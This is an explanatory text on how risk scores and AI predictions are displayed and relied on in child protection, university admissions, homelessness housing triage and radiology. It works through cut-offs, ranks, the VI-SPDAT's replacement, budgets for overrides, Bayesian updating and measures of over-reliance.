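| Ranking | 36th of this week's 200 calls | The size of the gaps between families, and the overall level of risk |
| Cut-off | "High risk" | Everything except which side of a line the family is on |
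| Colour | A red box | Usually the name of the outcome as well |

Rounding to the nearest per cent does the least harm, because no visit should depend on the difference between 14.73 and 15 per cent. Extra decimals would also suggest a precision that the model lacks. Rounding matters more for very small risks, because 0.6 and 1.4 per cent both become 1 per cent although the second is more than twice the first.

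A cut-off discards far more information. If it is set at 15 per cent, families at 14.9 and 15.1 per cent get different labels, while families at 15.1 and 70 per cent get the same one. This can be reasonable when staff have only two options. A hospital either pages a nurse about possible sepsis or does not, so it needs a cut-off. But a label that stays on the screen after that choice hides differences that may matter for the next one, such as how soon to visit. Colour usually follows the cut-offs and suggests a level of urgency that nobody has estimated. A red box comes close to a recommendation, which can influence staff more than the score alone would.

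### What "20 out of 20" means

Suppose the hotline receives 10,000 referrals in a year, and 1,000 of them lead to a foster placement within two years. The county sorts the referrals by predicted risk and divides them into 20 bands of 500, so that a score of 20 marks the riskiest 5 per cent. Of the 500 referrals in that band, 200 lead to a foster placement. The table gives invented but plausible figures for some of the other bands.

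| Score | Placements among 500 referrals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 40% |
| 19 | 120 | 24% |
| 17 | 75 | 15% |
| 11 | 38 | 7.6% |
| 10 | 35 | 7% |
| 1 | 10 | 2% |

This model is useful. A child in the top band is four times as likely to enter care as the average child reported to the hotline, and 20 times as likely as a child in the bottom band. But "20 out of 20" looks like certainty, and a supervisor who took it to mean that a child will enter care would be wrong about 300 of the 500 children.

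The top band also contains only a fifth of all the placements. The other 800 are among the 9,500 referrals with lower scores, where each child's risk is smaller but there are many more children. A county that visited only the top band would miss all 800. Some of these misses are due to the size of the band, since even a perfect model could fit no more than 500 of the 1,000 placements into a band of 500.

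Bands with equal numbers of referrals also misrepresent differences in risk. Moving from 10 to 11 adds 0.6 percentage points of risk, and moving from 19 to 20 adds 16, but the supervisor sees one step in both cases. Within the top band, predicted risks might run from 28 to 80 per cent. Most referrals have low risks that differ little, so the scale makes fine distinctions among them and almost none among the families in most danger. The display format can also make the same prediction sound more alarming, as when the seven-year-old's seemingly modest 15 per cent risk appears as 17 out of 20.

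### When everyone's risk falls

Now suppose the county starts to subsidise childcare, and every family's risk halves. The order of the families stays the same, so if the county recalculates the bands each year, the same kinds of families still get a 20. But only 100 of the 500 children in the top band now enter care. A supervisor who learned from experience what a 20 meant before the subsidy would now think the risk was twice as high as it is.

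After the subsidy, the seven-year-old's risk falls from 15 to 7.5 per cent. The county's nine-to-one weighting puts the cut-off for a visit at 10 per cent, so risk alone justifies a visit before the subsidy but not after it. The supervisor sees a score of 17 out of 20 both times. Because the score is relative, a family's score can even rise when nothing about that family has changed, if other families have become safer.

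The county could instead keep the first year's probability cut-offs between bands. Scores would then fall if risk fell, as long as the county kept the model calibrated. But the bands would no longer hold equal numbers, and a 20 would no longer mean the top 5 per cent. The better version depends on the decision. A supervisor can use a rank to choose whom to visit first, but a probability is more useful for judging whether a visit is worthwhile, and staff cannot work out the probability from the rank alone.

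### A fixed number of places

Agencies often choose ranks because they have a fixed number of places to fill. The hotline can make 80 visits for every 200 calls, so it visits the 80 highest-ranked families, which in the example are those scoring 13 or more. Those eight bands contain 695 of the 1,000 placements, and the lowest-ranked families visited have a risk of just under 9 per cent. If caseworkers fall ill and the county can make only 30 visits, the family ranked 36th no longer gets one, although its risk has not changed.

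The families ranked 80th and 81st might have predicted risks of 8.71 and 8.69 per cent. A model fitted to slightly different records could easily have reversed their order, yet only the family ranked 80th gets a visit. The county could draw lots among families close to the cutoff, which would at least make clear that the model cannot distinguish between them.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports an experiment at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions round. It measured how often two good models disagree about the same person and whether the disagreement affects experts' decisions. The researchers built two models that predicted, from grades, essays and other parts of the application, whether the university would admit an applicant. One learned from the previous year's applicants and the other from those of the previous two years. Their accuracy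 was almost the same, with AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878 in one validation test. Admissions officers saw the result as a decile, one of ten numbered bands that each hold a tenth of applicants.

The two models gave different deciles to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. Nearly half of these disagreements were by a single decile, which a tiny difference in probability can cause near a decile boundary. Disagreement was most common in the middle of the range and least common at the ends. The choice of model is therefore likely to matter more for a cut-off in the middle of a list than for one near the top.

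For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose which model's decile the officers would see. Among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, the admission rate was 0.42 percentage points higher when officers saw the higher decile instead of the lower one. The standard error was 0.33 points (p = 0.21), so chance could easily have produced the difference. Larger gaps between the models did not lead to consistently larger effects.

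The finding suggests that officers did not follow the score mechanically, but it does not rule out a smaller effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval extends to an increase of about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an increase of that size would improve their chances by a quarter, solely because of which model's decile the officers saw.

The officers saw a single decile and no sign that another model disagreed, so the experiment measured the effect of uncertainty they could not see. It did not test whether they would decide differently if shown a range, such as "6 to 8". It also cannot distinguish officers who ignored the scores from those who used them but gave little weight to small differences. The university presented the scores as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention and never used them as a cut-off. Small differences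 could matter much more in an agency that uses a cut-off.

### A questionnaire for housing

Homeless services in the United States have relied heavily on cut-offs and ranked lists. Since 2012, the federal housing department (HUD) has required areas that receive its funding to assess homeless people in a standard way and give priority to the most vulnerable. This history comes from *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023), the report of a three-year research project in Los Angeles (CESTTRR). Many areas chose a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT). By 2015, more than a quarter of the roughly 400 local planning areas reported using it.

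The VI-SPDAT for single adults has about 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reproduces the questions, which cover whether people can wash and feed themselves, whether they sell their prescribed painkillers, and whether they exchange sex for money or share needles. Answers that suggest vulnerability add points to a total between 0 and 17. The total is not a probability and is not tied to a specific outcome. Raji and colleagues describe it as a measure of the risk of returning to homelessness without further housing support, while CESTTRR tested it against hospital visits, arrests and deaths.

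Los Angeles once used the scores to order its queue for housing, according to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025). The scale has only 18 possible values, so something else had to determine the order among people with the same score. The dataset in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) covers 63,764 people whom Los Angeles assessed between 2015 and 2019, an average of more than 3,500 for each possible score.

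The city's cut-off did not narrow the selection much either. People who scored 8 or more had priority for permanent supportive housing, which combines a subsidised home with continuing help from support staff. CESTTRR found that over 60 per cent of the people assessed qualified, but only 8 per cent of those assessed moved into such housing within a year and 12 per cent within two. Most of the selection was therefore among people who had passed the cut-off, and depended on eligibility rules, people's preferences and what was available. Fourteen per cent of those who got supportive housing had no score.

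CESTTRR also checked whether high scores predicted harm by linking 71,747 assessments to county records for the following two years. A person had an "adverse event" if they went to a county hospital as an emergency or inpatient, had a mental health crisis, was in jail or on probation, received a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, or died. The VI-SPDAT's AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance. Among the tenth of people with the highest scores, 49 per cent had an adverse event.

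The tool also underestimated risk more for Black and Latino clients than for White clients. The researchers measured this by averaging 1 − p across people who had an adverse event, where p is their predicted probability of having one. A high average means the tool missed people who were in danger. The average was 5.9 percentage points higher for Black clients and 3.2 points higher for Latino clients than for White clients.

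Giving the same answers better weights raised the AUC to 0.64, so the old scoring scheme explains part of the weakness, but the answers themselves probably explain more. Staff often asked these intrusive questions at a first meeting, when few people would tell a stranger that they sell drugs. One caseworker described preparing clients a week or two ahead when the agency wanted to help them raise their housing score. The total therefore depends partly on how much clients trust the interviewer and how well a caseworker has prepared them.

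A model that added county service records to the questionnaire reached an AUC of 0.83, a large improvement. But it was partly predicting future contact with county services from past contact, so people who avoid hospitals would look safer than they are. Similarly, when a hospital used cost as a proxy for need, patients with poor access to care seemed to need less care than they did.

### The replacements

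The Los Angeles researchers kept to a questionnaire that staff could score by hand. They first fitted the weights for accuracy alone and then adjusted them to reduce the racial gaps, which left nine questions. The gap fell to 0.7 points for Black clients and 0.2 points for Latino clients, while the AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.60. People with experience of homelessness, service providers and officials then restored questions they considered important, bringing the total to 19, with little effect on accuracy or fairness. Among the tenth of clients who scored highest on this version, 57 per cent had an adverse event, compared with 49 per cent under the VI-SPDAT.

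CESTTRR recommended a priority flag for supportive housing at 17 points on the new scale, without making anyone below that ineligible. About 5 per cent of people in the old data would have reached 17. The gains in accuracy and fairness shrank steadily at lower cut-offs. But the researchers had reworded the questions so that people would answer more fully, and they expected average scores to rise even if nobody's circumstances changed. A fixed cut-off of 17 could then flag many more than 5 per cent. LA County HSH's training notice, *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), states that a 19-item tool has replaced the VI-SPDAT for adults.

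Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had earlier reached a similar conclusion about the VI-SPDAT. Its 2018 analysis found that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services, according to *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (2024). The county has since replaced the questionnaire with an algorithmic tool, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. By December 2020 the VI-SPDAT's makers had announced that they would phase it out, and *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (2025) notes that they no longer support it. Some areas still seem to use it, since Bitfocus' *Forms & Manuals*, a page of forms for homelessness staff, lists versions updated in June 2025.

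A weak score might still be better than what it replaced. CESTTRR suggests this could be true of the VI-SPDAT, because unaided staff have biases too, but did not test it. Agencies without a score often sort people into priority categories. Liu and colleagues cite research on housing vouchers in which such categories mixed several aims, including favouring the "deserving" poor, keeping help for local residents and meeting health needs. Those aims can conflict, but people can dispute a list of categories more easily than a total of 11 points.

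Any single list also treats housing as one kind of help that people need to different degrees. Some people with high scores might manage with a short-term rent subsidy, and some with lower scores might need permanent support. CESTTRR simulated an alternative that estimated how each person would fare in each type of housing and matched people to the available places. In the simulation, the share of people who did not return to homelessness within two years rose by at least 1.9 percentage points over past practice. Requiring the system to favour racial minorities in allocation or in outcomes reduced this gain by at most 0.01 points. As with the repaired hotline model, the results would be misleading if caseworkers had chosen placements using facts missing from the records.

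### Overrides as a limited supply

Staff can override a ranked list. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes case conferences in Los Angeles at which a caseworker and the official who matched people to housing could agree that a score did not represent someone's true vulnerability. Each override gives a scarce place to one person instead of another.

Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model overrides as a limited supply. In each period, a default rule gives a place to the neediest household. The caseworker can override the rule and give it to a household that would benefit more, but can do so only a fixed number of times. Let V(τ, k) be the total benefit the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, and let Δ be the extra benefit from overriding now. The best policy is to override when

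Δ ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of keeping the override for later. Suppose a caseworker can use one override in the next two weeks. In half of all weeks the default is already the best choice, and in the other half an override would add four months of stable housing. Saving the override for the second week is worth two months on average, so the caseworker should use it in the first week if it would add four months then.

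Now suppose that a useful override adds one month nine times out of ten and 31 months the tenth time. The average is still four months, and saving the override is still worth two. But the caseworker should pass up a one-month gain in the first week and wait for the rare larger one. Measuring the gains in days instead of months would multiply both sides of the rule by the same number, so the decision would stay the same. Pokharel and colleagues prove for a broad class of distributions that how often an ideal caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size.

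The model assumes that the caseworker knows exactly how much each household would gain, which is very hard to estimate. Few agencies set a formal limit on overrides either. More often, vacancies and the manager's tolerance for exceptions limit them.

The researchers compared the model with records from St. Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and scarcer transitional housing without a scoring tool. They fitted a simple decision tree to the caseworkers' choices, treated its predictions as the default, and counted departures from them as overrides. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter instead were 19 per cent lower if 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week. Those odds were 16 per cent higher after a similar rise in exits from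 shelters.

This fits the model, but as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, it also fits the simpler idea that caseworkers use what is available. Overrides were also more common on Mondays, perhaps because harder cases had waited over the weekend. The results still matter to an agency that tracks how often staff override a tool, because a rise in overrides may mean that a building has opened rather than that staff have lost confidence in the score.

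### Better predictions or more places

An agency that wants to reach more people in need can improve its predictions or pay for more places. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two using the prediction-access ratio, which Perdomo had introduced in 2024. They measure success by the share of the worst-off people whom the agency selects:

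Ratio = (increase in that share from more places) ÷ (increase in that share from better predictions)

A ratio of 2 means that the agency should add places unless they cost more than twice as much as the better predictions. The researchers first worked out the ratio for a simple mathematical model in which outcomes and prediction errors both follow bell curves. They measure accuracy by R², the proportion of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. Their formula gives the following results for an agency that wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population.

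| | Places, as a share of the population | R² | Share of the worst-off fifth selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20% | 0.25 | 43.6% |
| More places | 40% | 0.25 | 69.0% |
| Better predictions | 20% | 0.45 | 54.4% |

The extra places add 25.4 percentage points and the better predictions add 10.8, a ratio of about 2.4. The researchers show that for small, equal increases in R² and in places, the ratio is at least 1 across most realistic conditions and becomes very large when places are extremely scarce. Better predictions matter most in two situations. The first is when a model explains almost nothing, because even a slight improvement helps a great deal. The second is when a model is nearly perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need, because only the last prediction errors are left to fix.

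They then tested these results on records of 274,515 German jobseekers. Their model of how long people would stay unemployed had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15 per cent of spells lasted over a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. If job centres gave extra help to the quarter of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells, they would reach 56 per cent of the long-term unemployed. To reach three-quarters, they would have to help about 40 per cent of jobseekers. A decision tree simple enough to print on one sheet of paper lost only 1 to 8 per cent of the model's value, so a job centre might do better to use the tree and hire more caseworkers.

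These results depend on measuring success by the number of people found rather than the number helped, and on assuming that giving a place to someone who did not need it does no harm beyond using up the place. That assumption is reasonable for an interview at a job centre but less reasonable for the hotline, where a needless visit can frighten a family.

The answer also depends on costs and on whose gains count most. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates a programme of cash payments in Ethiopia, using survey data on 4,694 households. An agency can spend $13 to survey a household and predict how poor it is, or $100 to give one more household a payment. When the researchers counted how many poor households received money, extra payments did much more good than extra surveys but cost about eight times as much. For a programme of typical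 size, the two effects balanced out, and the best plan was to expand both together. When the researchers instead gave more weight to money that reached the very poorest, the best plan was to spend much of the early budget on surveys. The paper also cites a study in which outreach to prevent evictions worked far better when it targeted individuals rather than neighbourhoods, so individual predictions can be well worth their cost.

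Los Angeles had both a score that predicted almost nothing and far too few homes. In the German simulations, when selection was no better than random, improving the predictions did more good than adding places if there were already places for at least a tenth of the population. With fewer places, adding more could do more good. Los Angeles was close to that threshold, since 8 per cent of the people it assessed got supportive housing within a year. But rewriting a questionnaire costs far less than building flats, so the city had good reason to replace the VI-SPDAT even though that would not house any more people.

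The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) reports that on 11 June 2026 HUD announced that it was immediately suspending all its funding to the authority and to the wider Los Angeles homelessness system. If that reduces the supply of supportive housing, some people whose LA HAT scores would have qualified them for a home will no longer get one, although they are no less vulnerable.

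## Combining a prediction with what the decision-maker knows

To judge whether the hotline supervisor relies too much on a score, we need to know how much reliance would be right. That depends on how likely harm must be before a visit is worthwhile, and on how far the supervisor's own information should move the estimate. To set aside problems with the target variable, suppose the score is now a well-calibrated estimate of the chance that a child will come to harm if nobody visits.

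### When a visit is worthwhile

Suppose a visit brings a loss of 1 unit, which covers the caseworker's time and the family's distress, and a benefit of 4 units if the child would otherwise come to harm. If p is the chance of harm without a visit, the expected benefit is 4p. The county should visit when 4p > 1, that is, when p is above 25 per cent.

The cut-off was 20 per cent for a county that counted a missed child as four times as bad as a needless visit. That calculation counted a visit as a loss only if it was needless. Here every visit counts as a loss of 1 unit, so visiting a child in danger has a net gain of 3 units instead of 4, and the cut-off is higher.

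Medical researchers derived the same rule for when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although doctors have not widely used it in practice. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give it as

Threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. At the hotline, B is 3 and H is 1, so the threshold is again 25 per cent.

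The benefit of 4 units depends on how well visits work. Suppose the county counts harm to a child as a loss of 8 units, and a visit prevents it half the time. For treatments that aim to prevent the predicted outcome, Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment, as a fraction of the harm of the outcome, by the share of bad outcomes the treatment prevents. A visit does an eighth as much harm as the outcome, so the threshold is 1/8 ÷ 1/2, or 25 per cent. If visits prevented harm only a quarter of the time, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. With this formula, patients can decide how much the side effects matter to them, so two patients with the same risk can reasonably make different choices.

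### Adding private information

A neighbour calls the hotline about a family with a score of 20 per cent, which is too low to justify a visit. But the neighbour mentions that the mother's violent ex-partner has moved back in, a fact that no county database records. Suppose such a return has a likelihood ratio of 3, meaning that among families with this score, it is three times as common in those where a child will come to harm as in those where no child will.

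Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

Odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43 per cent. The expected benefit of a visit is now about 1.7 units, so the supervisor should override the score and send a caseworker.

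The same calculation is easier to follow using numbers of families. Among 100 families who score 20 per cent, a child will come to harm in 20. Suppose the ex-partner has returned in 12 of those 20 families and in 16 of the other 80.

| | Families | Harm if nobody visits | Net gain from visiting them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-partner has returned | 28 | 12 | (4 × 12) − 28 = +20 |
| Ex-partner has not returned | 72 | 8 | (4 × 8) − 72 = −40 |
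| All | 100 | 20 | (4 × 20) − 100 = −20 |

The lower the score, the stronger the private information must be to justify a visit. Its likelihood ratio must be above 1.33 at a score of 20 per cent, above 3 at 10 per cent and above 6.3 at 5 per cent. Private information can also justify not visiting a family, but at a score of 40 per cent the supervisor would need evidence that more than halves the odds of harm.

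Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of ordering a test before deciding. If the neighbour had not mentioned the ex-partner, the supervisor could have phoned the child's school to ask. Knowing the answer for all 100 families is worth 20 units, or 0.2 per family, so the call is worth making if its drawbacks amount to less than 0.2 units. For a family with a score of 5 per cent, the worst answer would raise the risk to only 14 per cent, so the call could not change the decision and would waste time.

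### Counting the same sign twice

Now suppose that the county's benefit records do list who lives with the child, and that the model used them. The 20 per cent score then already includes the effect of the ex-partner's return, and would have been about 8 per cent without it. If the supervisor still multiplies the odds by 3, the result is again 43 per cent, but it is wrong because it counts the return twice. A child will come to harm in only 20 of every 100 such families, and each visit loses 0.2 units on average.

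The override is now a mistake, even though the supervisor has heard the same call, seen the same score and reasoned in the same way. To tell the two cases apart, the supervisor has to know what went into the model, and even a list of inputs may not be enough. Suppose the model instead uses police call-outs to the home, which are more common when the ex-partner lives there. His return then adds less information beyond the score, and its likelihood ratio among families with the same score might be only 1.2. That would raise the risk from 20 to 23 per cent, which is too low for a visit.

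Double counting can cause much larger errors when the outcome is rare. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. Taken alone, a flag from either one means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the patient on independent evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on an X-ray, the second flag may add no information, leaving the chance at 6.5 per cent.

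Treating overlapping evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and statisticians sometimes build it into their methods. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) describes a Bayesian technique that merges human and model predictions and assumes the two are independent.

The best evidence that experts make this mistake comes from radiology. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did.

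The radiologists did not ignore the AI, since their estimates moved towards its predictions. To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable weights:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own information)

A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would work out the AI's likelihood ratio given what they had already seen. In the best-fitting version, radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information and treated the two as independent, even though the researchers had told them that the AI used only the X-ray, which they were also looking at.

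In Agarwal and colleagues' model, giving the AI too little weight only loses some of its benefit, but double counting can leave a person worse off with the AI than without it. Diagnoses improved when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, a hospital should have either a radiologist or the AI handle most cases alone. A court or child-protection agency that must leave the decision to a person cannot assign cases to the AI alone. Its staff and the AI may also have less evidence in common than a radiologist and an AI reading the same X-ray, which would make double counting less of a problem.

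### When person and model do better together

Complementarity means that the person and the model together decide better than either would alone. A person who combined the two perfectly could never do worse for having seen a prediction, because they could always give it no weight. Amin and colleagues split the effect of a prediction on a real person's decisions into two parts:

Gain = value of the new information − loss from combining it badly

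They then work out when the gain is positive for someone who weighs each source by its true accuracy but ignores the overlap, which is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. If the overlap is below half, this person always benefits from the prediction. If it is above half, a weak model does harm, because the error from double counting outweighs the benefit of the little new information the model adds.

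The table applies their formulas to a case where the person's own information is as precise as general background knowledge. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, and the table gives the model's precision as a multiple of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with model is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Below 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
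| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

In this theory, a sufficiently good model always does best alone, but only because the person never learns to allow for the overlap between the model's information and their own. The theory also covers only the accuracy of an estimate, not the other aims of a discretionary decision. It still suggests that a county should choose a model for the information it adds to what supervisors already have. A less accurate model that uses records the supervisors never see could help them more than a more accurate one that uses the call notes they can already read.

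An experiment in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives this idea modest support. In it, 421 people estimated house prices with the help of one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them, and the other used only features participants could understand. The model with the extra information cut participants' average error by 6.2 percentage points, and the other cut it by 6.0. When the display highlighted where the model had information that people tended to miss, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

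People often fail to use the information in a model's predictions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They also reanalysed data on 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes. The AI's predictions captured about 65 per cent of the value of all the available information, but the decisions of people who had seen those predictions captured only about 30 per cent.

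An expert can improve on an algorithm in some cases even without doing better on average. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), three radiologists did no better on average than eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung, but at least two of the radiologists did better on a sizable minority of patients. The algorithms could not tell apart the patients in one group, which made up nearly 30 per cent of the total. A supervisor's judgement is likely to be most useful for similar groups of families, who look alike in the county's records but differ in ways that a caller can describe.

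### Good advice that turns out badly

Researchers commonly define over-reliance as accepting wrong advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reports this definition and a broader one that includes delegating to a system when that is undesirable. The first definition works well for arithmetic or spelling, where a careful person could have found the error, but badly for predictions about people's lives, because a bad outcome will often follow even the best estimate.

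Seventy-two families score 20 per cent and have a violent ex-partner who has not returned. Their risk is 11 per cent, so the supervisor is right not to visit. A child will still come to harm in eight of these families. The common definition counts those eight decisions as over-reliance and the other 64 as good judgement, although the supervisor had the same information and made the same decision in all 72 cases.

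The 28 families whose ex-partner has returned have a 43 per cent risk of harm, so a supervisor who hears of the return and still follows the score is relying on it too much in all 28 cases. Under the common definition, only the 12 decisions that end in harm count as over-reliance.

We can avoid this problem by defining over-reliance as giving a prediction more weight than its information and the aims of the decision justify, and under-reliance as giving it less. Both depend on what the supervisor could have known at the time, so following sound advice is not over-reliance if the advice turns out to be wrong, and ignoring it is still under-reliance even if the decision turns out well by luck.

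Under this definition, someone can also make both errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but they could still become too confident when its prediction matched their own judgement, because they treated the match as independent confirmation.

### Measures of reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people follow the advice. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) shows that this rate alone reveals little about how good their decisions are. If advice is right 70 per cent of the time and people follow it 70 per cent of the time, their decisions could be right anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of the time. If they cannot tell good advice from bad, they will be right 58 per cent of the time on average, compared with 70 per cent if they followed all of it.

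For a yes-or-no decision, their framework implies that

Final accuracy = accuracy of the advice + right overrides − wrong overrides

with each term as a share of all decisions. Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them are right, which is the same reasoning that Grove and Meehl used against experts who depart from a formula. But accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. At the hotline, a right override gains 3 units and a wrong one loses 1, so overrides are worthwhile if more than a quarter are right. A supervisor who visits exactly the 28 families whose ex-partner has returned will be right about 12 of them. That lowers accuracy from 80 to 76 per cent, yet it is the best the supervisor can do.

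Most experiments now ask people for a judgement before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains a widely used scheme by Schemmer and colleagues, which defines four outcomes for cases where the first judgement conflicts with the advice.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps first judgement | Correct self-reliance |
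| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps first judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

Two ratios summarise the table. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in the top two rows in which the person rightly kept their own answer. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the bottom two rows in which the person rightly switched to the AI's. A perfect score on each is 100 per cent.

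Right and wrong in these ratios still depend on the outcome. Suppose the supervisor would have visited all 100 families before seeing the score, but the advice under the 25 per cent cut-off is to visit none. The best possible supervisor then visits the 28 families with the sign and follows the advice for the rest. That supervisor keeps the decision to visit in 12 of the 20 cases that would end in harm and drops it in 64 of the other 80, for ratios of 60 and 80 per cent. No supervisor with the same information could score 100 per cent on both, except by luck.

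*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. The researchers divide people's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the advice too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They separate the two by calculating how well the ideal decision-maker would do if they had to follow the advice exactly as often as the real person did.

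| Families the supervisor visits | Advice followed | Net gain | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 with the sign | 72% | +20 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 of the 28 with the sign | 86% | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| 28 chosen at random | 72% | −5.6 | 0 | 25.6 |

The supervisor in the middle row recognises the sign but overrides the score too rarely. The one in the bottom row overrides exactly as often as the ideal supervisor, but does more harm than good because they don't know which calls are exceptions. Urging that supervisor to trust the score more, or to trust it less, would not fix this.

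This distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations of the AI's answers had led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's wrong answers and rejecting its right ones.

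### Where the measures fail

Measures based on conflict cannot detect reliance when the first judgement and the advice agree. A supervisor who planned to visit and then sees a high score may have checked the score carefully or not at all. The harm from double counting also arises when the two agree, because the supervisor may become far too confident.

Outside experiments, researchers seldom know what decision-makers thought before seeing the score, because most agencies show it from the start. A supervisor who follows 90 per cent of recommendations might have made nearly all the same decisions without them. Researchers can measure how much the score influences people by randomly varying which score they see, as in the admissions experiment, but they can't tell from this whether the influence is too large.

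Laboratory studies record first judgements, but mostly from people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices. The studies also counted over-reliance differently. If the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person stays wrong, one approach counts the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues' approach excludes it.

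Missing outcomes are a bigger problem in the field. When a caseworker visits a family and the child is safe, nobody knows whether the visit prevented harm or was needless, or therefore whether an override was right. Selective labels cause the same problem in bail decisions. Agarwal and colleagues lacked definitive test results for most conditions, so they averaged the opinions of five specialist radiologists. A county could have experienced supervisors review old calls in the same way. But this would measure agreement with experts, and a panel that shared the supervisor's blind spots would miss the resulting errors.

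Some decisions have no correct answer even when the outcome is known. If two counties with different values set their thresholds at 25 and 17 per cent, only the second should visit a family on the basis of a 20 per cent score alone. A researcher who applied the first county's threshold to both would accuse the second of under-reliance. The Virginia judges who were lenient with young defendants who had high scores could face the same accusation, even if they fully believed the scores.

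Researchers can partly avoid this by asking decision-makers to estimate the risk as well as decide, as Agarwal and colleagues did. If a judge reads a score of 60 per cent, puts the risk at 60 per cent and releases the defendant anyway, any disagreement is about whether that risk justifies detention. If the judge puts the risk at 20 per cent, researchers can ask what private information could have moved the estimate that far. That information would need a likelihood ratio of one-sixth, meaning it is six times as common among defendants who return to court as among those who do not.

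## Why decision-makers defer, and why they sometimes do not

A measure of reliance can show that a supervisor follows a score too often, but not why. For example, a family may have a score of 20 per cent and a violent ex-partner who has just moved back in. A visit is worthwhile, but the supervisor sends nobody. The supervisor may have stopped reading the call notes after seeing the low score, or may have read them and misjudged how much the ex-partner's return raises the risk. The supervisor may also have judged the risk correctly but worried about having to explain a needless visit made against the tool's advice. The county would see the same decision in all three cases, but a course in statistics would help only if the supervisor had misjudged the risk.

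### Attention

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid without adequately checking other evidence. Psychologists first documented it in aviation and healthcare. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) quotes an early description by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick of automation bias as a short cut that "prematurely shuts down situation assessment".

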